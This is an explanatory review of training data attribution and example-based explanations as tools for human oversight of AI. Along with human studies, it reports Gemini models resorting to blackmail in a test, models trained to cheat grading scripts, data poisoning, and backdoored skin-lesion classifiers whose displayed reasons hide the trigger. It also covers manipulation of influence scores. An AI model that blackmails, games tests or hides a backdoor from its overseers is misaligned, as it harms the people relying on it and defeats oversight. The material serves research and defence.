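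An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a portrait whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the portrait was very different. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a landscape that most resembled *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones. Without Jones's works, it produced almost the same landscape.

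They measured how often this happens with a false attribution rate:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

p₁ is the share of generated images whose closest match stays the same after the researchers remove that match. p₂ is the share whose closest match stays the same after they remove something else at random, which corrects for changes that have nothing to do with the match. Suppose the match survives its own removal in 60 of 100 cases and a random removal in 80. The false attribution rate is then 75 percent.

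The rate rose with the size of the training set, for both pixel and semantic similarity. It also rose almost without interruption in two further series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothing.

"False" here means only that the model did not need the matching image. Either of two nearly identical paintings can make the other unnecessary, as with the guideline and the case report that stated the same margin. The test would then count an attribution to either painting as false, even if the model learned that composition from the pair.

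### A group can matter when none of its members does

In an interview with the university's news office, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output" (Gordon, 2026, *When AI art has no author*). This doesn't follow. If a proposal passes by 70 votes to 30, it would have passed without any one of its supporters, but the votes in favor still had an effect.

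Dai and Gifford base their definition on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, which starts from what would have happened without the supposed cause. Such definitions are known to have trouble when an outcome has more causes than it needs. The study shows that single images, people or artists were mostly unnecessary for a given output, but not that they contributed nothing to it.

The published study is more careful than the quotation. Dai and Gifford say that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and they note that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many influential examples at once. They suspect that influence fades because large datasets repeat the same useful features in many places. If so, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute, and the same decline should appear in other kinds of model, but neither has been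 shown yet.

Attribution can still explain a good deal when it is applied to groups of examples. In the 2024 version, removing all the images of one digit reduced how often the model generated that digit by about as much as retraining without them did. Earlier successes, such as MAGIC's accurate predictions and the removal sets that Su and colleagues found for kNN, also involved groups of examples.

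The dermatologist might find it useful to know that the software would have called the mole benign if it had been trained without one clinic's photographs. The hospital could then check that clinic's labels and camera, and retrain the software without its photographs if necessary, even if it couldn't identify one decisive photograph.

It is hard to know which groups to test. A set of 162,770 images contains about 13 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more. The ensembles can't test them all either. In the table of six photographs, removing A and F together would switch off all four networks. Removing A and B would leave only network 4, which never trained on D, so the test would remove D as well. Developers can avoid this by choosing the groups before training and treating each one as a unit, but they have to guess which groups will matter.

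The choice of group also limits what the results for artists show. The 50,000 artworks came from 2,108 artists, or about 24 works each on average. Removing one artist may make little difference because others painted in the same style, so it doesn't test the effect of removing the whole style.

Single examples are more likely to matter where the data are sparse, as with the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital model. Similarly, a handful of photographs may determine how the software classifies a very rare type of mole. An overseer is more likely to find a responsible example for such a mole than for an ordinary one with thousands of similar photographs in the training set.

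Dai and Gifford also suggest that a company could use unattributability as a defense against copyright claims by arguing that its model did not need access to a particular work. But a company that trained on the work had access to it. The argument would also let the company tell each artist that their work made no difference, even if the model could not exist without the artists' combined work.

### From shared words to shared themes in language models

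Nobody has repeated Dai and Gifford's experiment on a large language model, so the evidence for these models comes mainly from estimates of influence. The best-known early work, a 2023 EK-FAC study by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, found that influence was uneven but spread over many training passages, and that a typical output did not depend on just a few of them.

When a small model wrote that it wanted to continue existing, the passages with the highest influence scores often shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the top passages dealt with related themes, such as machines with a survival instinct. A passage also lost most of its estimated influence if the key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

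These findings are influence functions' estimates of what would happen if the models were trained without certain passages. The researchers did not retrain the large models to check them. If the pattern is right, larger models make an overseer's work harder, because a short list of passages covers only a small part of the total influence, and the passages on it may share no wording with the output.

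OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a response from one of the institute's open models and searches the training data for long stretches of the same text, word for word. Anyone can check a match by comparing the response with the document. A match doesn't show that the document caused the response, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents. The search can also miss a document that the model learned from, because the model can use what it learned without repeating the wording.

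Other tools make this distinction less clear. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a feature called Influence Tracing, which embeds the user's prompt and fetches the nearest documents from a collection of training text. Eidt and Feldhus say only that these documents may have influenced the response, but the feature's name could easily lead a user to assume more. Like Steerling's passage search, the feature doesn't measure influence, and Dai and Gifford's results for images give reason to doubt that the closest document was necessary for the response.

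### Traits that a reader cannot see in the data

Experiments on distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, show that a person who has the right examples still cannot always see what they taught the model.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a teacher model with a particular preference, such as for owls, to generate strings of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, but a student model trained on the numbers still acquired it. The effect also occurs with computer code and written reasoning, but it mostly requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model.

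A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its love of owls. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

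η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

This is never negative, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. The weights that affect the numbers may also affect what the student says about owls. If the two models start from different weights, the same change can have a different effect, and the argument no longer applies.

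An overseer could have a complete and correct list of the responsible examples here and still see only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that standard checks of training data would miss the signal.

### Deleting the examples fails, but replacing the answers works

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described a similar problem in a more realistic setting. Their Gemini models expressed distress when users repeatedly told them they were wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. Removing examples of these unwanted behaviors from the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly badly.

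To find out why, they fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model had written the answers. Blackmail and doubts about the date appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not with the original answers from the Olmo data. The distress depended less on which model had written the answers.

The researchers then looked for smaller sets of prompts that might be responsible. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where either model played a role. They tried three changes:

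| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| Olmo data | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost as before |

The chosen Gemini answers were enough to produce each trait, but the model still acquired it when the researchers deleted them, apparently because the remaining Gemini answers taught something similar. Replacing the chosen answers with answers from another source prevented the trait by giving the model examples of different behavior in the same situations. Luo and colleagues found much the same with their rewritten replies.

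Removing a few training examples may not change a language model's behavior, just as removing a few neighbors may not change a one-sided vote. Google DeepMind notes that attribution methods usually predict the effect of removing a few examples, so they are poorly suited to a trait that any sufficiently large part of the data can produce. A developer who wants to know whether certain examples can cause a trait should add them to clean data, because deleting them tests only whether the model needs them. In one of these experiments, Gemini's answers to 89 of the 10,000 prompts were enough to increase blackmail.

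The result comes from an informal research update on two traits, and its cause is uncertain. Subliminal learning seems unlikely because the teacher and student started from different weights. Role-playing may simply make blackmail more likely. If so, a person who read the answers could have noticed the connection, though probably only after someone had suggested it.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) used a teacher model that favored gambles and sometimes made up justifications for them. Student models trained on its answers could learn to rationalize breaking a rule even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so a reviewer searching those dilemmas for broken rules would have found none.

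By contrast, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained student models on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on comparable questions, but the students were no more censored than the model they started from. CTGT, the company behind the study, has an interest in the result because it released one of its financial models alongside the paper. Still, students don't automatically inherit a teacher's traits, and whether they do probably depends on the trait, the prompts and the models involved.

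### Harmless examples that become harmful together

An example's effect can also depend on the other examples in the training set. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned responses to 7 percent of test questions that included the instruction, about the same as before the training.

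The researchers then added clean examples with an ordinary instruction until only a fifth of the data showed cheating. Under the special instruction, the rate of misaligned responses rose to 16 percent, and the misaligned responses themselves were worse. The rate under the ordinary instruction did not change.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the cheating examples, the task and the special instruction always appear together, so it's unclear from these examples which one is responsible for the bad behavior, and training tends to link the behavior to the task. The clean examples contain similar tasks without the instruction or the cheating, so adding them leads training to link the behavior to the instruction instead. The model then behaves badly whenever it receives that instruction.

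An auditor who tested the cheating examples alone would have found them almost harmless, and the clean examples would have passed any inspection. Yet removing either group would prevent most of the effect. The same example can have a different effect in another training set, so it makes little sense to give each one a fixed score for harmfulness. This evidence comes from small models and specially constructed data, so how often this happens in ordinary training is unknown.

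### Searching the gradients for a hidden trait

A trait that nobody can see in the training text may still be visible in the gradients, which reflect how the text changes the model. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used gradients to look for such a trait without specifying it in advance.

Rosser and colleagues needed data in which they already knew the answer, and took it from research on data poisoning, which means planting training examples that give a model unwanted behavior. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that survives even when another model paraphrases every example. Rosser and colleagues compared this poisoned data with clean data, and report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the planted trait. They note that asking a language model to read the documents can work well when the behavior is obvious, but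 that this becomes much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the dataset.

This is encouraging for an overseer who suspects that something is wrong with a dataset but doesn't know what. But the test was easier than most real cases because the researchers had a clean dataset for comparison and knew that someone had planted a trait. A developer whose model starts to threaten people usually has neither advantage. Identifying the trait also doesn't identify a responsible example. The developer might learn that a dataset teaches a model to favor a certain politician without finding any single document that teaches this by itself.

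## Do examples help people judge and correct AI decisions?

An accurate list of the examples responsible for an AI's output is useful to an overseer only if it helps people judge that output. Some experiments on this measure whether people like an explanation or trust the model more, which does not bear on oversight. Others measure outcomes that do, such as whether people can predict what the model will do, how accurate people and the model are together, or how many of the model's errors people catch.

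People can like explanations that don't help them spot an AI's mistakes. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked 950 people to judge AI predictions with the help of explanations. Participants said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Yet many had just accepted explanations of wrong predictions, and participants rated their understanding of the explanations lower after seeing their scores.

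### Convincing people or informing them

Suppose the dermatologist accepts 80 percent of the software's correct diagnoses and 50 percent of its wrong ones. The hospital then adds five similar photographs to the screen, and the two rates rise to 95 and 65 percent. The dermatologist now trusts the software more but is no better at telling its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones, since the gap between the rates is still 30 points, and informative examples would widen it.

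Overall accuracy can hide this difference, because it depends on how often the software is right:

share of diagnoses judged correctly = p · a + (1 − p) · r

Here p is the share of the software's diagnoses that are correct, a is the share of correct diagnoses that the dermatologist accepts, and r is the share of wrong ones that the dermatologist rejects. If the software is right half the time, the dermatologist scores 65 percent with or without the photographs. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the photographs raise the score from 77 to 89 percent, but only because the dermatologist accepts more diagnoses, and accepting all of them would score 90 percent.

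### Neighbors and heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared nearest neighbors with heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier. In the study, 320 online participants saw an image with the classifier's label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three closest training images from the predicted class.

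On ImageNet images of everyday objects and animals, participants judged 76.1 percent of labels correctly when shown neighbors, 72.4 percent with the confidence score alone, and between 72.1 and 73.9 percent with heatmaps. On dog breeds, neighbors reduced accuracy to 57.2 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for the confidence score alone. The tests were hard, with two-thirds of the labels wrong and half of those errors caused by images the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent.

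Neighbors seem to help when an ordinary viewer can see the relevant difference. In one case the classifier labeled a bee-eater a lorikeet, and the neighbors showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But when the classifier confused two similar dog breeds, the neighbors looked almost the same as the pictured dog, and people who didn't know the breeds tended to take the likeness as confirmation of the label.

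The result for dogs also depended on how often the classifier was wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores without the altered images and weighted the remaining cases by how common they are in the full collection. Neighbors then scored highest, at 82.9 percent, slightly above the 81.1 percent from a rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold. Most explanations in this study made people accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right.

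Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. Those shown neighbors scored 76.7 percent and those shown heatmaps scored 68.0 percent, but each group had only five or six people, so this is weak evidence. The researchers were experts on classifiers rather than on the things in the pictures.

### Seeing only the neighbors that agree

In that experiment, an ordinary classifier produced the labels and the neighbors were added post hoc. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested neighbors whose votes determined the label. One classifier used plain kNN with k = 20. Another took the 50 closest images, reranked them by how well five pairs of patches matched, and let the top 20 vote. The display for this second classifier put boxes around the matched patches.

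They recruited 709 participants, about 60 for each type of explanation on each of two image collections. Half of the labels were wrong. For bird species, participants accepted these shares of labels, in percent:

| What participants saw | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 89.9 | 58.8 | 31.1 |
| Neighbors from plain kNN | 96.3 | 66.8 | 29.5 |
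| Neighbors with matched patches | 86.0 | 46.6 | 39.4 |

The study does not state the 96.3 percent figure, but it follows from the reported averages. Participants shown plain neighbors accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect, and became no better at telling them apart. They caught 33 percent of the errors, while participants given no explanation caught 41 percent. The neighbors had produced the label, so even an explanation that faithfully shows how a model decided can mislead people.

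The choice of which neighbors to show probably contributed. Participants saw up to five neighbors that had voted for the winning species and none that had voted for another. They also saw the winning species' share of the votes, but a percentage is easier to overlook than five pictures of similar birds.

The table doesn't compare the displays on equal terms, because the classifiers made different mistakes and so each group judged different labels. A cleaner comparison kept the patch-based classifier and its neighbors but hid the boxes, and people's accuracy fell from 69.7 to 65.7 percent. The boxes gave people some idea of what the pictures had in common, and the researchers suspect that boxes on irrelevant background also made people doubt the label. In one case, both classifiers mistook another bird for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the plain neighbors accepted the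 label, and all three who saw the matched patches rejected it.

The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, where participants with no explanation scored highest, at 81.6 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for those who saw plain neighbors. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had found the opposite on the same dataset. Their experiment gives better evidence about the effect of adding neighbors to a given system, because every participant judged the same classifier.

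### Showing the other candidates

If people are too easily convinced by examples from one class, designers can add examples from other classes. For instance, a bird that closely resembles a Caspian tern may look even more like an elegant tern. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on bird species with 60 people who were not bird experts. One group saw the five closest training images from the predicted species. The other saw one image from each of the five species that the classifier ranked as most likely.

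When people saw examples from several species, they rejected 49.3 percent of the wrong labels, up from 22.3 percent. They also accepted fewer correct labels, 79.8 percent compared with 91.0 percent. But the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels grew from 13 to 29 points, so people were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious of every label.

Half of the labels in this test were wrong, but the classifier is right about 88.6 percent of the time. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 ordinary bird pictures, the results would be:

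| What people do or see | Errors caught (out of 114) | Correct labels rejected (out of 886) | Labels judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 88.6% |
| Five images of the predicted species | 25 | 80 | 83.1% |
| One image from each of five species | 56 | 179 | 76.3% |

With examples from several species, people would catch 31 more errors but also raise 99 more false alarms. The examples would raise overall accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 71 percent of the time. The dermatologist might still want them, because a false alarm may lead to a second opinion, while a missed error may leave a melanoma untreated. When a model is accurate, a hospital should look at how many errors people catch and how many false alarms they raise, because people can score well on overall accuracy by accepting every decision.

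### Prototypes that make wrong answers believable

Kim and colleagues tested prototype networks as well as heatmaps. They hired participants through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and hid the names of the bird species, so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. They believed these shares of predictions, in percent:

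| Model or method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| GradCAM (heatmap for an ordinary classifier) | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet (heatmap that determines the output) | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for an answer one already has in mind. The results fit that description, but they don't show that the explanations caused the belief, because the experiment had no comparison group without explanations. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge.

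In another task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. When the model was right, participants picked the correct answer 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 percent with ProtoTree and 71.2 percent with GradCAM. When the model was wrong, the GradCAM figure fell to 26.4 percent. The researchers didn't test the prototype networks on cases where the model was wrong.

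They also asked which of the four answers the model would choose, again only for the two heatmap methods. BagNet always chooses the answer whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so people only had to find the reddest heatmap. They succeeded about half the time when BagNet was right and 30 percent of the time when it was wrong. So people may know a simple decision rule but be unable to apply it by eye. Similarly, ProtoTree's users answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but could not reliably tell ProtoTree's right predictions from its wrong ones. One reason may be that the network's measure of which patches are alike differs from people's.

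*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these tests. HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, although many such networks don't work that way. It also asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which can vary greatly between people. The missing scores matter most for oversight, because they would have shown how much each match counted. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays after trying them on people, who found ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelming. A complete prototype explanation might therefore be more informative than a simplified one for a patient expert, but less informative for everyone else.

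### Evidence about the case itself

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction, which was wrong in six cases. In eight cases they also saw how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. In the other eight they saw the two most similar training examples with their correct answers.

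The feature weights didn't improve people's decisions and led people to follow more of the AI's errors. With examples, people relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI had done alone. They could not have achieved this by copying the two examples' answers, which would have been right only 63 percent of the time for income and 60 percent for professions.

These examples revealed little about how the AI had reached its prediction, because the AI combined many decision trees while the software chose the examples by measuring the distance between inputs. They could still help because the known incomes of two similar people are evidence about a third. People did better with these examples even though the examples hadn't determined the output, whereas in the bird experiment the neighbors did determine the output and people did worse with them. As with citations,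 an example that doesn't reflect how the model reached its prediction can help an overseer judge one case correctly, but it is little help in checking whether the model is sound.

The participants' comments suggest other reasons. With examples, people could look at the case first and form their own opinion. Highlighted words drew their attention immediately, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less." People also took examples with different answers as a sign that the prediction might be unreliable.

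The study was small, with only three wrong predictions per person for each type of explanation, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature weights at helping people decide when to rely on an AI.

### Whether a similar case is a good reason

The people affected by a decision may see examples differently. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in the UK to rate fictional automated decisions, such as those about loans, promotions and car insurance. In one, a driver doesn't qualify for the cheapest insurance, and the insurer tells her about an earlier customer with a similar age and driving record who had an accident the following year.

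When 65 participants compared four kinds of explanation for the same decisions, they tended to rate the explanation that cited a similar case as less fair than the others. The difference was most consistent in comparison with explanations that stated what change would have altered the result. Among 325 people who each saw only one kind of explanation, differences between scenarios hid any effect of the explanation. In interviews, one participant objected that another employee's poor performance didn't mean the candidate would perform badly.

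These ratings measure perceived fairness, and every decision in the study went against the person concerned. But the objection raises a real problem for anyone contesting a decision. Sarah can't dispute Claire's accident, and learning about it doesn't tell her what to change. Telling a loan applicant that they would have succeeded with £2,000 more income gives them something to check or act on.

In *Position*, Dodge (2022) argues that developers should avoid case-based explanations unless the model is a nearest-neighbor classifier or something similar. For other models, the explanation implies a way of deciding that the model doesn't use. Dodge earlier helped test a program that explained predictions of reoffending by counting identical people in the training data, for example "6 of 10 reoffended." In 16 percent of test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the model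 predicted, so the explanation contradicted the decision. Such an explanation is a poor justification to give a defendant, as Dodge says, but the contradiction can warn an overseer that the case needs review, just as disagreement among a mole's neighbors can.

Dodge's other objections also apply to nearest-neighbor classifiers. Two drivers may look similar only because the insurer has no record of something that matters, such as how much they drink. Showing Claire's record to Sarah raises a privacy problem, because details such as age and driving habits may identify Claire even without her name. Dodge also cites experiments by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples didn't improve people's performance but did persuade them to follow advice even when it was wrong. According to a survey by Keane and Kenny that Dodge quotes, fewer than five of 1,102 papers on post hoc examples tested them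 adequately on users.

### Physicians reading heartbeats

Most participants in the image experiments were not experts on what they were judging. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) worked with 11 physicians and three medical students, who judged single heartbeats from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The software classified each beat as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat.

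One display gave the prediction, its probability and the segments of the curve that had mattered most. Another showed the 50 nearest training beats, colored by type and ordered by similarity, and let the physician lay their curves over one another. The most common type among the neighbors was the prediction. A third display added an editor for changing the beat, for instance by stretching it, to see how the neighbors changed. Participants agreed with these shares of predictions, in percent:

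| Display | Agreed when correct | Agreed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted segments | 64 | 73 | −9 |
| Neighbors | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| Neighbors and editor | 67 | 50 | 17 |

When participants saw highlighted segments, they agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Seven of the 14 participants first leaned toward the right answer and then found reasons to accept the software's wrong one. When participants saw neighbors, they agreed with fewer wrong predictions, but they often asked for more information about the patient instead of naming the right type. Each person saw only four wrong predictions per display, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

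The physicians could also use the neighbors to correct the software. For one irregular beat, most neighbors were normal, so the software labeled it normal. A physician compared the curves and saw that the normal neighbors had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, while the new beat and the irregular neighbors did not. The physician correctly overruled the software. Doing so required medical knowledge and a display that included the irregular neighbors, even though they were in the minority.

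The editor didn't further reduce agreement with wrong predictions, but ten participants used it to test their ideas about the software directly, which they couldn't have done with a list of neighbors alone. One physician suspected that the software had classified a beat as irregular because it was narrow, stretched the beat, and saw the neighbors become more normal.

Participants also noticed possible faults in the data. Some neighbors labeled "normal" looked irregular to them, and they asked how the beats had been labeled. The people who labeled each beat had also seen the beats before and after it, which neither the software nor the participants could see. An engineer could respond by checking the labels or by giving the software the surrounding beats.

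The participants didn't recognize every fault, however. One irregular type made up only 2.7 percent of the training data, so the software sometimes filled the list with beats that looked quite different from the new one. Participants found these neighbors confusing but didn't suspect that the software had too few examples of that type. They understood the problem when the researchers explained it afterward, and Suresh and colleagues recommend telling users how the training data are distributed. For the dermatologist, that could be a line on the screen showing how many photographs of each diagnosis the case base contains.

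## Can the examples be manipulated?

The physicians who compared heartbeats had no reason to suspect the neighbors they were shown, because the researchers wanted a fair test. Outside a laboratory, the examples may come from someone with an interest in the decision. A vendor may want a diagnosis to look well founded, and a company accused of copying may want an artist's work to look unimportant.

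How someone could mislead an overseer depends on what they can change. A developer controls the model and what the overseer sees on screen. An intruder or a supplier of photographs may be able to change only the stored data, while a patient or loan applicant may be able to change only the input.

### A developer who changes the model

A dishonest developer could display examples that the model never used. Anyone who can run the model on the same mole would find this out. A model built to produce misleading examples is harder to detect, because running it again produces the same ones.

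In *Birds look like cars*, Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek made such models from ProtoViT, the prototype network that matches small pieces of images. Instead of projecting each prototype onto a training image of the same species, they used patches from other pictures and adjusted the model to fit. The table shows accuracy on bird species, in percent:

| Version of ProtoViT | Prototypes from the training images | Prototypes from birds of other species | Prototypes from cars |
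|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

The two larger models stayed close to 85 percent with prototypes taken from cars. In one explanation, the main reason for labeling a bird a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The model does use the headlight's embedding, and the score would change without it, but the headlight is only a reference point. The last layer has learned which species tend to lie near that point, and the picture of the headlight doesn't show why they do.

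Nobody would accept a headlight as a reason for naming a bird. The models with prototypes from other birds are more worrying, because a viewer who doesn't know the species would find the heads and wings plausible. Similarly, a vendor could show the dermatologist textbook pictures of melanomas that were never used to train the network.

The second experiment used PIP-Net to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Baniecki and Biecek gave it a backdoor by training it to change its answer whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the photograph. In one version, the displayed reasons stayed almost the same as for the unmarked photograph, while in the other they changed to patches that seemed to support the new answer. With the most easily manipulated network, the pattern changed 91.0 percent of answers in the first version and 97.3 percent in the second. Accuracy on unmarked photographs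 stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 87.6 percent.

The dermatologist would see a diagnosis with boxes around parts of the lesion and none around the corner. Looking through all the prototypes beforehand wouldn't help, because the images that illustrate them don't contain the pattern. Sometimes the deception failed and the display highlighted the pattern. With other networks, and on bone X-rays, the success rate was as low as 75 percent and accuracy fell by up to 6.4 points.

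The researchers also tested whether PIP-Net would decline pictures unlike its training data. Their models, trained on skin lesions or X-rays, treated about 65 percent of bird photographs as familiar and never declined to answer. A hospital should therefore test this safeguard before relying on it.

Both experiments show that a developer can make a model display reasons that aren't the real basis for its decisions, while keeping it accurate. They don't show how often this happens in models built without intent to deceive, because the attackers had full access to the network and its training. Baniecki and Biecek nevertheless conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The compression experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is better evidence for that conclusion, since they gave the network flawed data but never tampered with its explanations.

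Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for uses where security matters. These models first predict properties that people have named and labeled, such as "ragged border", then compute the output from those properties. A developer couldn't swap the named properties for pictures of cars, but nobody had yet tested whether such a model could contain a hidden backdoor.

### Moving an example up the influence list

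A developer can also manipulate training data attribution. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a developer who calculates influence scores honestly but trains the model to produce the desired ones. A developer might do this for money, for example by colluding with a data supplier whose pay depends on the scores.

Researchers picked 50 training images at random from each of three image collections and tried to make each one the most influential. They succeeded for 64, 88 and 74 percent of the images while losing at most three points of accuracy. With no limit on the drop in accuracy, the success rates rose to between 85 and 94 percent. Giving an image extra weight in training was never enough to make it the most influential. The manipulation works because many models can give nearly the same answers yet differ in the gradients and curvature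 used in the influence formula.

Images that already had very high or very low scores were the easiest to move. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some datasets contain examples that no logistic regression model could rank near the top. These experiments used simple classifiers with no more than about 206,000 weights on top of a fixed image network, so they don't show how easily a developer could manipulate the scores with a large language model.

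In another experiment, the developer changed how confident a model was without changing any of the labels it assigned, so comparing only the labels would not have revealed the change. This altered the influence scores, which a standard procedure then used to reweight the data for a second model that was meant to be fairer. The second model's gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions was up to 16 percentage points larger than it would have been without the manipulation.

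Inventing the scores would be riskier than changing the model, because an auditor could detect it. In a logistic regression with one feature, each influence score is a number for the training example multiplied by a number for the test case, so the scores of any two training examples keep the same ratio across test cases. If photograph A scores 2, 4 and 6 on three test cases, photograph B might score 1, 2 and 3, but it can't score 1, 2 and 9. With more features the pattern is less obvious, but an auditor can still check it with enough test cases. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. This check would not catch the altered models, because their scores follow the formula.

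### Choosing the method that gives the right answer

A company that can choose the attribution method could mislead an overseer without tampering with anything. In a November 2026 comparison, Schoenegger and Roth found that different kinds of method rank documents very differently, and they warn that someone acting in bad faith could select the method that suits their claim. The overseer would see a correct result from a published method and might never learn about the other methods.

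Suppose four unrelated methods each have a one in ten chance of wrongly leaving an artist's work off the list of influential images. A company that tries all four has a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of finding at least one that leaves the work off, and it can then report only that result. An artist's lawyer could likewise search for a method that puts the work at the top.

### Someone who can alter the stored data

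If an intruder changes photographs in a kNN case base, the dermatologist sees ordinary-looking neighbors and a vote that adds up. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, calculated how many changes a decision can withstand. In the worst case, each added, altered or deleted example takes one vote from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is therefore safe against

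⌈(a − b) / 2⌉ − 1

changed examples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A tie-breaking rule can raise this number by one. The limit is one change for the first mole, with four votes to one, and none for the second, with three to two. With 1,000 neighbors and a vote of 900 to 100, the limit would be 399, but nobody could read through all those neighbors. A short list is easier to check and also easier to overturn.

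The researchers measured this guarantee on standard image collections, using a variant in which every stored example within a set distance votes. When an attacker could alter up to 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, the variant's guaranteed accuracy was 22.9 points higher than that of one leading defense and 40.8 points higher than that of another. Both of those defenses train many models on parts of the data and combine the models' votes, so one bad example can corrupt several of them. On photographs of everyday objects, measuring distance with CLIP's embedding instead of raw pixels raised kNN's guaranteed accuracy by 43 points when an attacker could alter 500 images. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot affect the embedding. If the hospital trains its embedding on the same photographs, an intruder might move many neighbors with a few changes.

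Suppliers can also alter their own data to make it look more important. In one experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a supplier contributed 100 of 11,000 images of handwritten digits. Changes too faint for people to notice raised these images' share of the places on the lists of influential images from 0.98 to 6.31 percent, while random changes of the same size had no effect. On a larger image network, the share rose only from 0.95 to 1.76 percent. The supplier needed the answers of an earlier version of the model, but not the model's weights or other people's data.

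The method exploits the fact that unusual examples tend to have more influence. The altered images may therefore really have affected the model more. If so, the scores were correct but didn't measure what the buyer wanted to pay for.

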